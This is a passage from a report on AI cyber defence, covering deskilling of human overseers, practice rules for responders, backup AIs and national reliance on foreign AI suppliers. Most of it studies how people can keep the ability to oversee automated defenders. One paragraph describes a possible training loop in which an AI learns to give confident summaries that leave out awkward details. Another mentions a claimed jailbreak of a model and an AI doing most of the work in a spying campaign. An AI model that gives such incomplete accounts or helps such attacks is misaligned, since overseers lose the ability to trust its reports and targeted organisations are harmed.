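Stopping the defender during a real attack may leave the attacker unopposed, so the hospital needs a simpler system that takes over. It could keep existing blocks in place, continue to stop known malicious programs, and send every other decision to the person on call. Staff also need a list of the defender's recent changes so that they can reverse the wrong ones without reconnecting a machine that an attacker still controls.

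A hospital can test all of this on a copy of its network, starting without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The testers could make the defender isolate healthy machines and measure how long staff take to notice, stop it and restore the machines. Those times would replace the guesses about *W* in the threshold rule. If nobody answers the page for an hour, the hospital should give the defender less freedom at weekends or pay someone to work weekend nights.

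## Keeping the skills that human checking depends on

A night-time drill shows whether staff can take over from an automated defender today, but not whether they could still do so after two years of watching it work. Engineers faced this problem long before AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where computers ran the process and people stood by for emergencies. Automation took away the daily practice that kept operators skilled, but they still had to take over in the hardest situations.

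After months of monitoring, an operator who once controlled a plant smoothly may overcorrect and make it swing out of control. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Monitoring weakens their ability to diagnose faults too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a security analyst paged at 3 a.m. has to start without that preparation.

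Bainbridge thought that checking the computer was "an impossible task" for operators in some automated plants. The owners had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operators, then asked the operators to judge those decisions. She noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which later generations would not have done. Operators of the most successful automated systems might therefore need the most training, because they would rarely have to step in.

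### How supervising AI agents weakens the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Its supervisor approves one request after another and gradually stops reading closely. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is partly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The supervisor also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at spotting mistakes in it.

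The AI could also get worse. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, they may reward output that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out awkward details. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but don't show it happening.

Their remedies include:

- **Committing first.** Reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's.
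- **Unaided practice.** Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Planted errors.** The organisation inserts known mistakes into the AI's output. If a reviewer misses one, that can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.
- **Rotation.** Staff move between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- **Separate roles.** The reviewer doesn't benefit when the AI's work gets approved.

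They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision or overrule the AI less often. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game the measures.

Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. A hospital that plants errors for its staff to find can reduce this risk by putting them only in copies of old cases and telling staff that it does so.

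One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must monitor as they happen. Adaptation could still help supervisors direct their attention, since they may learn where a particular AI tends to go wrong, but it won't preserve skills they have stopped practising. The proposed remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, so employers should test them on their own staff before relying on them.

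### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation's verification capacity is its staff's ability to detect a given kind of error without their usual automated checker. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation decides how much of this capacity to keep.

Staff skill fades without practice or training, and both cost money. While the checker works, skilled staff catch some errors it misses. A better checker leaves fewer errors for them to catch, so the organisation gets less for its money and cuts back on practice. If the checker then fails, the staff are less able to manage without it. This happens in the model without anyone being careless, since the managers foresee all of it and account for all the losses from missed errors.

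The model adds up the evidence available for telling faulty work from sound work:

*E* = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

Here 0.25 is what people without special training can notice, *K* is the staff's skill, and *C* is what the checker contributes. If the organisation wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, it detects this share of errors:

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and 1.645 is the threshold that produces 5% false alarms.

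The table compares two organisations after a long period in which their checkers have worked without interruption.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution (*C*) | 2.25 | 16 |
| Staff skill kept (*K*) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Detection at the start of an outage | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection after ten periods of outage | 77.8% | 71.5% |

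The organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the stronger checker works (*E* = 16.73), but only 21.5% when it fails (*E* = 0.73). One more unit of staff skill would have raised detection to only 99.5% while the checker worked, but to 37% at the start of the outage. The organisation kept little skill because its checker usually works. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the outage begins, so the gap narrows to about six percentage points after ten periods.

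The result requires that improving the checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill. In this model, that is always true if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. It is also true at lower rates if the checker, helped only by what untrained people notice, detects at least half of the errors. The earlier alert filter, which caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts, would meet that detection threshold. With a weak checker and a very strict limit on false alarms, improving either the checker or the staff's skill can make the other more useful, because neither may have enough evidence alone to justify an alarm. The model also leaves out the possibility that some real tools make expert interpretation more valuable.

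All of the model's inputs are assumptions, including that staff lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker is out of action 20% of the time over the long run. A "period" has no fixed length. The detection rates therefore come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The model gives good reason to test whether a better checker has weakened the staff's skills, but it can't predict by how much.

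Over the long run, the organisation with the stronger checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. During outages it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. The long-run average might matter more for most businesses, but in the model, errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, whereas an attacker could wait for an outage or cause one.

A hospital should therefore set a minimum detection rate that its staff can meet without AI at any time. In the simulation, a minimum of 50% raises the total cost by about 15% for the organisation with the stronger checker. A cheaper measure is to accept more false alarms during an outage. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases that organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%, though staff would need time to investigate the extra alarms.

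### How much skill to hold in advance

Retraining staff once the checker fails doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training works. Gan and Gan show how much extra skill would cover the gap. Suppose adequate checking needs a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first takes effect four periods after the outage begins.

If the staff start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. They meet the requirement only at the start. To have a skill level of 1 left after three losses, they need a starting stock of

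1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

The exponent is three because the starting stock must cover the first three losses alone, and the training arrives in time for the check after the fourth. More generally, if the requirement is *R*, a share *q* of skill survives each period, and training needs *L* periods to take effect, the starting stock must be at least *R* / *q*^(*L* − 1).

The 10% loss and the four-period delay are also assumptions, chosen for clear arithmetic. At the 15% loss used in the simulation, the starting stock would be 1.63. These figures measure skill, so a stock of 1.37 doesn't mean 37% more staff. For example, with 10% losses and 5% false alarms, staff need to detect about 60% of errors when the outage begins in order to still detect half at the last check before training helps.

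The organisation needs less in reserve if trainees are about to qualify or if working without the checker restores some skill. If an AI service fails for an afternoon, the hospital needs staff who are good enough that day and almost no reserve beyond that. It needs the reserve for longer interruptions, such as the loss of a foreign supplier.

### Evidence from doctors and pilots

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marked possible growths on the screen, which they used on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies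 in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues list this larger caseload as a possible cause. The largest falls occurred at the centres with the highest initial rates, which may have been unusually high by chance. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, less than before it arrived, though that difference could also be due to chance. Doctors might have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or the patients and working conditions might have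 changed, although the study adjusted for patients' age and sex.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterward. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before AI use to after it.

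Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. In that case, the doctors may have been paying less attention on days without AI, and retraining might be the wrong remedy. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of roughly five points. Less experienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. A Japanese study also found no evidence of lost skill, but its researchers call for larger and longer studies in *Reply to Henry and East*.

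Research on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual control skills but get worse at tracking what the aircraft is doing, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Manual flying seems to need practice too. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. If incident responders resemble pilots, they most need to practise working out what an intruder has done and can most safely neglect typing commands.

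Long reliance on automation can also erode skills in office work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

None of these studies tested security staff, and the medical results conflict. The studies justify measuring whether responders are losing skill, but not assuming how much they have lost.

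### A practice rule for incident responders

Reactor operators and airline pilots already need recent practice to do their jobs. Under US rules, as Gan and Gan describe them, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

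The pilot rule shows the danger of counting only what is easy to count. Making three landings is little evidence that a pilot can diagnose a fault. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

An equivalent rule for incident responders could look like this. The amounts are starting points to adjust after the first round of tests.

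| Element | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Spend at least 24 hours a quarter investigating alerts without seeing the AI's verdict |
| Individual test | Once a year, judge 50 attacks and 50 harmless cases without AI, none of them seen before |
| Team exercise | Once a year, respond to a simulated attack for a full day with the AI off, without warning, and include a kind of attack that nobody has rehearsed |
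| Return to duty | Complete 40 supervised hours after missing the practice minimum or failing the test |
| Records | Log the cases each person diagnosed and report the test results to the risk owner |
| Change of AI | Repeat the individual test six months after replacing the AI or giving it more authority |

Analysts can practise without the AI's help while patients stay protected. The AI can keep monitoring the same alerts but hide its verdict until the analyst has written their own, interrupting only if an attack needs an immediate response. It can also keep blocking such attacks under the organisation's approval rules.

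If the annual test and the exercise each take eight hours, the rule takes up 112 hours of each responder's year, or about 6.6% of a 1,700-hour working year. A team of ten would therefore need roughly two-thirds of an extra post. A small hospital could share the exercise and test cases with neighbouring hospitals.

A responder who catches 40 of the 50 attacks has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The test can therefore detect a sharp drop in one person's skill but not a small one. If all ten responders judge different cases and together catch 80% of 500 attacks, the plausible range for the team is about 76% to 83%. That is precise enough to compare the team with its minimum, including any margin for skill it would lose during a long outage. The test must also count harmless cases that staff wrongly flag.

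### How juniors become senior

A practice rule can preserve the skills of today's experts, but those experts will eventually leave. Happe and colleagues warn that if AI does all the basic scanning, alert sorting and log analysis, newcomers will lose the work they used to learn from. They might be able to run powerful agents without knowing enough about the underlying systems to notice when an agent fails.

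Most respondents to ISC2's 2026 survey said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, but 53% thought it was creating new types of entry-level role.

Working in a new role doesn't necessarily teach people the skills of the old one. In an Anthropic experiment described in Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, a skill junior analysts also need to learn. The experiment covered only one short task, so the engineers who used AI might have caught up with more practice.

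*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why good intentions may not be enough to preserve these skills. If the AI is usually right, a junior who follows its advice makes a sensible choice each time, but after a thousand such choices has had almost no practice at judging cases alone. Employers also have an incentive to let juniors rely on the AI, because juniors who work unaided are slower. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats the output lost to unaided work as an investment in the skills that a firm will need when its AI fails.

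The effects of not training juniors may take years to appear. Suppose a security company has ten senior responders, one leaves each year, and a junior takes five years to replace one. If the company stops hiring juniors, its existing trainees replace the people who leave for five years, and then the senior team starts to shrink. If the company resumes hiring after losing two people, it loses five more before the first new recruit is ready, which leaves three. It could hire experienced people from competitors, but this won't work for every company if competitors have also stopped training juniors.

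Employers would therefore have to pay juniors partly to learn. A trainee could start with past incidents whose outcomes are known, writing down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Next, the trainee could investigate a sample of live alerts on less critical systems, and a senior analyst could review any disagreements with the AI. This work would also be of some immediate use, because independent verdicts can reveal mistakes the AI makes repeatedly. Later, the trainee could join outage exercises and share on-call duty with a senior responder.

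### Simulation and AI tutoring

The traditional way to learn was not very efficient. In the SOC where only 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks, an analyst who sorted 100 alerts a day would see one attack about every 100 working days. A simulator could present dozens in a week and show the right answer after each. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with focused practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did.

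Bainbridge pointed out that trainers can't simulate faults they don't know about, so they should teach general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. AI attackers may reduce this problem. On AISI's Zero Energy range, models found ways in that nobody had planted, so a similar attacker could surprise the trainers as well as the trainees. But a simulated network lacks much of what makes a real hospital difficult, such as undocumented systems and doctors who need an answer immediately.

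AI could also teach, but how it helps seems to matter a great deal. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports arithmetic and reading experiments with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The paper also describes an earlier study in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice lowered school students' later unaided performance. A version designed as a tutor partly reduced this harm.

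*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people's later skill was more closely associated with how much they kept reasoning independently than with how often they asked for help. An AI tutor for junior analysts should therefore ask for a hypothesis before offering a hint, and point to an overlooked log before revealing the verdict. The paper's experiments were short and used simple tasks, so they don't show whether several years of such tutoring would produce a good senior responder. An employer could find out by giving some trainees the tutor and others ordinary instruction, then testing both groups without AI.

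### A second AI in place of a human reserve

Some organisations may not need a human reserve for every task. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be small or zero if another checker remains good enough, or if the organisation can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. By their formula, if a second AI no better than the weaker checker took over from the stronger one, detection at the start of the outage would rise from 21.5% to about 53%, with no change in staff skill. But a dependable backup would also give the organisation less reason to train its staff.

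Hugging Face filled a gap of this kind during the July intrusion by switching to a second AI model, though skilled people chose the replacement and directed the investigation.

The backup's value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main AI. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the main AI's outages also disable the backup, both are down for almost nine hours. Two AIs can share a cloud provider, an underlying model or a login system, and an attacker who wants to disable both will look for such a connection. A backup that runs on separate equipment, with a model from a different developer, is safer than a second subscription to the same service.

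A backup AI that runs only during outages won't help if the main AI keeps running but starts making mistakes. The hospital should have the backup continuously check a sample of the main AI's decisions, and should decide in advance what happens when the two disagree. A skilled person can investigate if the case isn't urgent, but urgent cases may need a default response, such as disconnecting a system from the internet until someone can look.

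The annual exercise can also compare the backup alone with the backup plus staff. If the staff add nothing, even on unfamiliar attacks, the hospital has little reason to keep paying for unaided practice in that function. It would still need someone with authority to switch to the backup.

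## What a country must keep to defend itself

A hospital whose AI fails can switch to a backup or call in outside experts. If one model defends most of a country's hospitals, power companies and ministries, they could all lose it on the same day and call the same experts. The size of the reserve each one needs therefore depends partly on what the country has prepared.

To defend itself, a country needs access to capable models, computing power to run them, people who can direct them, legal authority to act, and a way to continue if it loses any of these. A surplus of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. For example, an agency may know that an attacker is inside a water company's network but have no power to order the company to disconnect it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank with funding from Google's charitable arm, notes that no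 single US agency is responsible for hardening both government and private systems. The US applies a patchwork of rules to 16 sectors of critical infrastructure.

### Why headcount tells less than it did

The number of trained people a country employed used to be a reasonable guide to what it could do in cyberspace. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that human capacity limited how quickly analysts could study targets, how quickly operators could write exploits, and how many campaigns a team could run at once, and that AI is removing these limits. Its two lead authors work for companies that sell AI security products, but there is some evidence for the claim. *Scaling Intelligence*, Vinh Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did 80%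 to 90% of the work against about thirty targets.

In defence too, AI changes how much the same number of people can do. Suppose a serious incident occupies six responders without AI and two with it. A country with 75 responders can then handle 12 incidents at once without AI and 37 with it, so two countries with the same number of responders could differ threefold in capacity.

A finance ministry might notice that 25 responders with AI can also handle 12 incidents, and cut the other 50 posts. This would cause no problems while the AI worked. But if years of relying on AI had left responders out of practice, each incident might take 7.5 of them during an outage. A country that had kept all 75 could then handle ten incidents, while one that had kept 25 could handle three. Headcount is therefore a useful measure of how much capacity would remain in a crisis, provided staff have kept their skills,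 even though it is a poor measure of ordinary capacity.

Some crisis work also has to happen in person. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that many utilities need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. If a model recommends running a pumping station by hand, someone who knows which valves to turn still has to go there and do it.

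CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, shrank from about 3,400 staff to about 2,400 during 2025. The cuts were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, so they aren't evidence that AI had replaced anyone. CSIS calls the recent upheaval among federal cyber staff unprecedented, but notes that an executive order of June 2026 announced plans to hire more cybersecurity experts. The order also has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, with CISA helping to coordinate.

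The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, about four a week. The UK government's AI efforts include the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the pilot in which departments scanned their own code.

Ukraine has fewer resources than Britain and a much heavier load. Its national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, about 16 a day, according to OpenAI, though the two countries define incidents differently, so their counts can't be compared directly. In September 2026, OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to its security models for defending civilian infrastructure. But a team with 16 new cases a day has little time to train for working without AI, and an outage during the war could be especially dangerous.

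### The case against relying on a few foreign suppliers

Aybars Tuncdogan's RUSI commentary argues that human skill will decide contests between equally equipped sides, but it also considers what happens when one side loses its equipment. He argues that the UK cannot defend itself with experts alone, because they can't substitute for the best models at finding vulnerabilities, so it needs access to those models. But a small number of companies, mostly abroad, supply them, and relying on those companies creates a new weakness.

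A foreign AI supplier could raise its prices, tighten its safety rules or change owners, and its government could restrict exports. The model also has to read source code and system designs to find flaws in them, so the supplier may hold a detailed record of a country's weak points. A spy working at the supplier, or an attacker who broke into it, could then obtain that record.

Tuncdogan doesn't think the UK can avoid this by building everything itself. It lacks the capacity to compete with the largest companies, and its government expects computing power under national control to be the smallest part of the UK's total. He proposes a mixture:

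- **Proprietary models** do most of the work on less sensitive systems, where their better performance is worth the dependence.
- **Open-source or national models**, running on local machines, handle classified data and highly sensitive code.
- **A British platform** sits between the users and the models. It sends each task to a suitable model, keeps the records and limits how much any supplier sees. If one supplier becomes unreliable, the platform can send its work elsewhere.
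- **Comparisons between the two kinds of model** show which flaws the national ones miss. Organisations would share the results, with sensitive details removed, so that the government knows where to invest.

The platform is the most useful part because it makes switching routine. Without it, every hospital and ministry would have to rewrite its own tools during an emergency.

Mixing proprietary and national models can leave a country's most secret systems with more undiscovered flaws than its ordinary ones, a drawback that Tuncdogan mentions only indirectly. If the best proprietary model finds 90% of the flaws in a program and the national model finds 70%, the secret systems would have three times as many undiscovered flaws. A government could reduce the gap by persuading a supplier to install its best model on government computers. The code would stay private and the current version would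 keep running if the connection failed, but the supplier's government could still block updates.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The US government soon showed how quickly access can end. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day because, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, it had no reliable way to enforce a restriction by nationality.

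The order required a licence for any export or domestic transfer of the models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An official told the outlet that the government acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic thought the concern was about Fable 5, and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Foreign defenders had no part in the decision and received no notice of it.

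Americans regained access first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again two weeks after the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as opposing this arrangement in the long term.

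The cut-off could have been worse. Anthropic's older models kept working, and a European Commission spokesman said that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, while it sought access to Mythos. An order covering several companies and their older models would have left far fewer alternatives. A contract with a second American supplier therefore protects a country if one company fails, but not if the US government restricts both.

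The EU's position was unclear. The German Marshall Fund reports that the EU agreed in early June that its cybersecurity agency would get Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission was still hoping to "intensify" talks about access. Both reports could be true if the agency did not yet have working access, which a country needs before it can use the model to investigate an attack.

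Many allied governments took the episode as confirmation that Washington had a "kill switch" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Politicians and other prominent figures in the UK, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to leading models critical infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 national AI projects in 2026 (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*).

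Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, doubts that any country, even the United States or China, can build all of its AI alone. He recommends "managed interdependence", in which each country keeps control where that is useful and practical and relies on partners for the rest. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move in this direction, with European systems handling national security data and American ones serving businesses. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French one. These proposals are close to Tuncdogan's and share the difficulty that the home-grown system has to be good enough for the most important work.

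### Who gets the restricted models

Access to the strongest security models depends on where a defender is and what it protects. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the new partners included organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

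Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per partner, but it favours global software companies and large countries. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so no attack on its health records could directly affect 100 million. Small countries still benefit when a global company fixes the software they use, but they get less help with systems that only they run.

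OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels for organisations it has vetted. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that, in tests, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 2%, and the ordinary version to 1.5%. A country could therefore belong to the programme and still find that the model refuses the hardest work, so it should check in advance which requests the model will answer.

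In September, OpenAI limited the full security abilities of its next model, Astra, to a small group that included the US government, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later, OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping defenders with few resources (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). This consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's models, training, technical help and partnerships, which the company wants recipients to use within about six months. American water systems, electricity providers, local governments and smaller banks come first, along with non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI said it would extend the programme to partner countries, and it made its offer to Ukraine less than three weeks later.

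The subsidy could do a lot of good for a water company that couldn't otherwise afford such a model. OpenAI says it had already helped utilities confirm and fix flaws after attacks on US water systems, while the water kept running. But the subsidy doesn't pay for permanent staff, and six months is too short to train many. A utility that rebuilds its defences around a subsidised model may also find it hard to stop using it when the price rises.

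The US government has a similar incentive to depend on OpenAI. Under the company's agreement with the federal purchasing agency, licences that normally cost $15 per user per month are free and usage is half price. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer. The US government at least has legal power over OpenAI, while a foreign government that accepts a comparable discount has to rely on its contract and its relations with the United States.

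### What open-weight models can replace

A country without access to these programmes can use an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer publishes so that others can run it on their own machines. No foreign government can switch off a copy that the country has already downloaded. Sensitive code can stay in the country, and the operator can often remove restrictions like those that held up Hugging Face's investigation in July.

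The main drawback is that these models are behind the best ones, though estimates of the gap vary:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Many other companies will have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards |
| CSIS, mid-2026 | Most assessments suggest that China already has similar abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year |
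| German Marshall Fund, after the July intrusion | Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon |

These are forecasts and judgements, not measurements, and only some Chinese models are open-weight. Anthropic's forecast is also about when rivals will match a model from spring 2026, and the leading companies will have better models by the time they do.

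AISI estimates that the time horizon for security tasks doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open-weight model six months behind the best model would have a horizon about 2.4 times shorter, and one 12 months behind would have a horizon about 5.9 times shorter. If the best model could reliably do tasks that take an expert ten hours, the first could do tasks of about four hours and the second tasks of less than two. This is a rough estimate that assumes open-weight models follow the same trend, and recent models have progressed faster than the trend predicts.

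Whether an open-weight model is good enough for a country's defence depends on the attacker. A criminal using the same model has no technical advantage over the country, but an intelligence service with a better one does. Even then, the country's defenders know their own networks and can change them. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer discuss separating the computers that control machinery from office networks, which needs no AI and which many organisations still haven't done.

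A country also has to trust the model it downloads. Testers might not find a weakness that a rival state had planted in it, so the model should run on an isolated network and be unable to change live systems without approval. The country also needs enough computing power to run many copies during a crisis, when every organisation wants one.

### Faster automation or a closer look first

Recommendations for the United States differ mainly on how fast to automate. CSIS wants the country to move quickly, ideally within months, because rivals may soon have similar models. Under its plan, the federal government would coordinate the search for flaws, share patches and require better security in the software it buys. Congress would pay for help to small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. CISA would oversee a national system for reporting breaches, and a new research centre would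 manage the data. CSIS expects human oversight to remain essential but doesn't say which decisions people should keep.

Nguyen worries that organisations are removing people without noticing what those people did. He argues that cybersecurity has rested on three unwritten assumptions: sophisticated attacks would stay expensive, login systems built for people would work for whatever came next, and a person would be involved in important decisions. An analyst who paused at something odd often stopped an attack, though nobody had designed that pause as a safeguard. A company may find that its approval of system changes became automated two years ago without anyone deciding to automate it.

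He wants the White House's National Cyber Director to work with CISA and others to inventory these assumptions within six months, covering civilian federal systems and critical infrastructure. Companies would keep a similar list and review it every year.

Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, leans towards giving AI more autonomy. He thinks it doesn't work to have a model merely alert a person to a possible attack on a sensitive military network, though he would be cautious about giving it full control. He worries that officials instinctively protect human accountability and existing procedures when they should treat defence as an operation against an opponent.

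Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, puts more emphasis on national power. He wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead through export controls, domestic investment and more infrastructure. That might protect American defenders for longer, but it is less reassuring for allies, since the June order used export controls against them.

Nguyen's inventory would take time, but some of what CSIS recommends needn't wait for it. Agencies could start using AI to scan code and draft patches at once, because this removes few human safeguards. They should do the inventory before they automate approvals or let AI change systems that people depend on for water or medical care. CSIS notes that the strongest results for AI defence still come from controlled settings or pilots, which is a good reason to check first where a mistake could do the most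 harm.

### Decisions that stay with officials

Governments keep some decisions for officials even when an AI could do most of the analysis, such as whether to blame another state for an attack. An AI can compare malicious code and trace servers, perhaps better than any analyst. But a public accusation may reveal how intelligence agencies got their evidence, and it can damage relations with the accused. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 caused more than $10 billion of damage, by Buchanan's estimate, and the British and American governments publicly blamed Russia nearly eight months later. Faster analysis would have reduced some of that delay, but officials would still have had to decide whether to accuse Russia publicly.

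Retaliation is more dangerous because the victim may misidentify the attacker. If Hugging Face's intruders had triggered an automatic counterattack, it could have damaged OpenAI, which was only running a test, or innocent organisations whose machines the agents had used. Under international law, a state that retaliates against the wrong country is responsible for the harm. In the United States, the president or an official with delegated authority approves such operations, and Sulmeyer says officials at his former level bring options to the most senior decision-makers. An AI could prepare those options. Blocking an attacker inside a country's own networks carries far less risk of starting a conflict, so governments can give AI much more autonomy there.

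Officials also decide whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for spying. In the United States, they do this through the vulnerabilities equities process, which weighs the value to intelligence against the danger to everyone who uses the software. AI changes this calculation because a rival may find the same flaw sooner. If a secret flaw has the same chance of coming to light each day and lasts *T* years on average, the chance that it comes to light within *t* years is

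1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

Older RAND research, cited by RUSI, found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. At that rate, the chance that an exploit stops being useful within three months is under 4%. If AI cuts the average to six months, the chance rises to 39%. The six-month figure is illustrative, but CSIS expects rivals could find some of these flaws within a few months. It therefore recommends that the government keep none of the zero-days it discovers while reviewing new AI models.

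This recommendation makes sense for flaws that any strong model can find, but disclosure helps only if someone fixes them. Sulmeyer says the existing process is disappointing when a company is slow to act on officials' warnings. Glasswing's long queue of unpatched flaws suggests that such delays could be common.

Companies have also taken over part of the decision. Buchanan calls Glasswing one of the first private versions of the equities process, because Anthropic decides who hears about flaws that affect many countries, and when. A government that wants its officials to decide will need either its own models to find the flaws or an agreement with the companies that find them.

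### Losing the main supplier during an attack
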